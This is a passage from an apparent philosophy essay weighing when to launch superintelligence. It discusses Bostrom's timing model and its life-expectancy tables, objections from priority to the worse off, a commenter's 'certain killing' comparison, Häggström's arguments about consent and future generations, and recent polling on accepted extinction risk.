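*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of failure today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The paper applies the formula to an average person. Applying it to our three people, and supposing that the risk of failure falls by 10% a year, gives the following waits.

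| Risk of failure today | 60 years left | 40 years left | 9 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 years | 8 months | Launch now |
| 50% | 12.7 years | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 80% | 17.2 years | 13.8 years | 4.3 years |

In the middle row, an immediate launch gives all three people an expected 700 years. Waiting 9.4 years raises the younger person's expectation to about 980 years and cuts the older person's to about 410. Each would lose almost 300 expected years under the other's preferred date. Ex ante Pareto can rule out some dates, such as a launch in 30 years, which would be worse for all three people than a launch in 12.7 years, but it doesn't rank launching now against waiting 9.4 years. Anyone who sets a date has to weigh some people's prospects against others', so they can't justify the date by saying it was the best bet for everyone.

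The paper's later models add discounting, better quality of life, diminishing returns and safety tests. In one model, the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, and the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and launch with a risk of about 21%. Bostrom also expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study a finished system that nobody has yet deployed. In many of the models, the best plan is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

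Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. This depends partly on how we count lifespan. The old get priority if the worse off are those with the fewest years left, but the young do if the worse off are those who have lived the fewest years so far, which would favour a later launch. Bostrom tests the second measure by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, with a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He finds it more plausible to count total lifespan, which gives the two equal claims.

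Another view is that a life is mostly complete at about 70, so further years add little. This would favour a much later launch, because the young could lose most of a normal life while the old would have little to gain. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive at 80 mainly because of illness, loneliness and declining abilities, which a successful launch is supposed to remove.

That reply is reasonable, but the argument ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence, whereas Otsuka, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey are concerned with who actually ends up worst off. If the launch fails, an 80-year-old dies at 80 and a five-year-old dies at five. Someone who gives priority to the shortest complete lives has to weigh the risk of such early deaths against the deaths of children from disease during a delay. Concern for the worst off therefore doesn't clearly favour an early launch.

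### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom remarks that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A commenter on the forum where he posted the paper, who had also reprogrammed its first timing model, thought this footnote undid much of the argument. Compare two deals:

- *Shared risk.* There is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone can expect 1,400 years.
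- *Certain killing.* We kill 97% of people, and the other 3% can expect 1,400 years.

If we choose the victims at random, both deals give each person 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 they have now, so both are improvements under the simple model. The commenter thought almost everyone would find the second deal horrible, and added that the first is even worse if we care at all about future generations, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants.

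Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the two have the same expected results. He also pointed out that the random killing would give people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians.

This last reply uses the distinction that divides Frick from his critics. It groups Bostrom's gamble with version (d) of the thousand-person scheme, where one draw decides for everybody, while certain killing is closer to versions (a) and (e). We can extend the earlier arguments to both deals. Frick's decomposition test rules out certain killing if somebody must kill people after the draw picks them, whereas a launch is a single act that, at these odds, improves the average person's prospects. The Principle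 of Full Information also rules out certain killing if it would be wrong to kill 97% of people by name. As with other correlated risks, it doesn't settle whether to take the shared risk of a launch.

Contractualists who measured complaints only in years would have to side with the survivors, because each victim of certain killing loses 40 years, while each survivor would miss 1,360 years if we refused the deal. To reject the deal, contractualists need to add that the victims' complaints are stronger because the victims end up worst off, or because we would be killing them. The survival lottery required a similar addition.

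The commenter is right that a rise in everyone's life expectancy can't be enough to justify a policy, since a policy that is certain to kill some people can also produce one. But this doesn't show that the shared risk is wrong for the same reason, because under it no one's 1,400-year life depends on somebody else being killed. The point about descendants is a separate and serious objection. Sharing the risk is fairer among people now alive, but worse for the survival of humanity, because if things go badly, nobody is left to start again.

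A real launch might also fall somewhere between the two deals. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone. And if a successful launch extended the lives of only the rich, the people who had faced the risk without benefiting would have a complaint against those who gained.

### Passengers in the same car

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines being in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. But the driver at least asks the passengers, and AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

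Everyone in the taxi shares the same fate, so no passenger can complain that another gained at their expense. But they could still complain about the driver, even if the jump is a good bet. Suppose all the passengers have swallowed poison, and the jump would get them to hospital five minutes sooner, raising each one's chance of survival from 50% to 80% even after accounting for the risk of a crash. The jump is now in everyone's interest, but if the driver has time to ask the passengers and doesn't, the driver still ignores what Enoch calls their sovereignty.

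Developers who launch superintelligence would be risking their own lives too, as a driver does, and this helps their case a little. Thomson's bystander lacks this defense, because he would turn the trolley onto somebody else but not onto himself. But being willing to risk one's own life doesn't give anyone authority over other people's lives. If the launch fails, nobody will be left to make this complaint, so anyone who takes it seriously has to do so before the launch.

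The comparison with surgery has the same gap. Another commenter on the paper objected that it treats the operation as a utilitarian planner's decision and ignores the patient's own preferences. A surgeon would need a conscious patient's agreement, but a single decision to develop superintelligence would affect all eight billion people, including those who refuse.

Häggström accepts that this makes the medical model of consent a poor fit. If each person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and any weaker rule would expose some people to a risk they had refused. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. A later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, suggests the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum.

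As with a vote among the thousand people, those who lost could still say they never agreed, and young children, who have the most years to lose, would have no say. But there may be years in which to hold a vote. The demand for a vote also applies to delay. A government that bans superintelligence for 30 years also decides for the man with nine years left, who might gladly take the risk. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each group of them may prefer to wait. The old man's complaint seems weaker than that of someone killed in a failed launch, since nobody took anything he had, but he should have a vote too.

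### Häggström's other objections

Häggström objects that the 2026 paper omits consent, among other things. He also objects that it considers only people alive today, when many of them, including him, care about future generations. The author acknowledges this restriction, but Häggström thinks the acknowledgment makes things worse. He calls it a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In his view, readers come away thinking that we should hurry, while the author can claim only to have worked out what follows from one perspective.

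The charge is partly fair. Philosophers often explore a single perspective, and the paper acknowledges its limits near the beginning and again at the end. But it states without any such qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy and Russian roulette is not. Whether that is true depends on whose interests count, because a patient's death in surgery does not prevent all future generations from existing, as human extinction would.

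The restriction also has a large effect on the recommended launch date, because even a fairly modest concern for future generations would justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk of failure today is 50% and falls by 5% a year. Under the first timing model, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, as the commenter with the reprogrammed model proposed, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would be half as high, at 16%.

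Häggström's remaining objection is that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. It does consider concern for relatives, and concludes that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels young people's wish to save their grandparents. But it leaves out other preferences, such as wanting humanity to continue. Häggström thinks an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of living to 1,000, would swear in disbelief rather than name a figure such as 1% or 95%. He argues that going ahead with superintelligence on the grounds that such people misunderstand their own interests would be paternalistic, and extremely so if the risk were 95%.

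### What risk people would accept

The newest polling bears indirectly on Häggström's guess about the average person. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

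The poll asked voters what they expected, not what they would agree to, so this result doesn't show that they accept the risk. People who expect a disaster may still leave it off a list of two issues because they feel powerless to prevent it, or because rent and medical bills are more pressing. Some may not fully believe their own answer.

By contrast, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This is a journalist's observation, not survey data, and the drug is a poor example because patients do accept dangerous treatments when their disease is deadly enough, which is Bostrom's point. The plane is a better comparison for a healthy 20-year-old, who doesn't urgently need rescue.

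A few people have stated the highest probability of extinction from AI that they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed calling this the "Faust parameter" and put his own at 2%. Häggström explains that Aaronson would accept this risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson was therefore considering the survival of the species, so his 2% doesn't directly contradict a 97% threshold that concerns only existing people's life expectancy.

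Häggström warns against using any such figure as a limit for individual AI systems. If developers ran a separate 2% risk with each new release, the chance that humanity survived would fall below half after 35 releases. Each release might be a good bet for everyone when judged alone, so a person who accepted a 2% risk would need to say whether they accepted it for each release or for all releases combined.

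A survey could test these claims more directly by telling people their own odds with and without a launch, then asking whether they would take the gamble for themselves and whether a company or government may take it for everyone. An 80-year-old could sensibly answer yes to the first question and no to the second.
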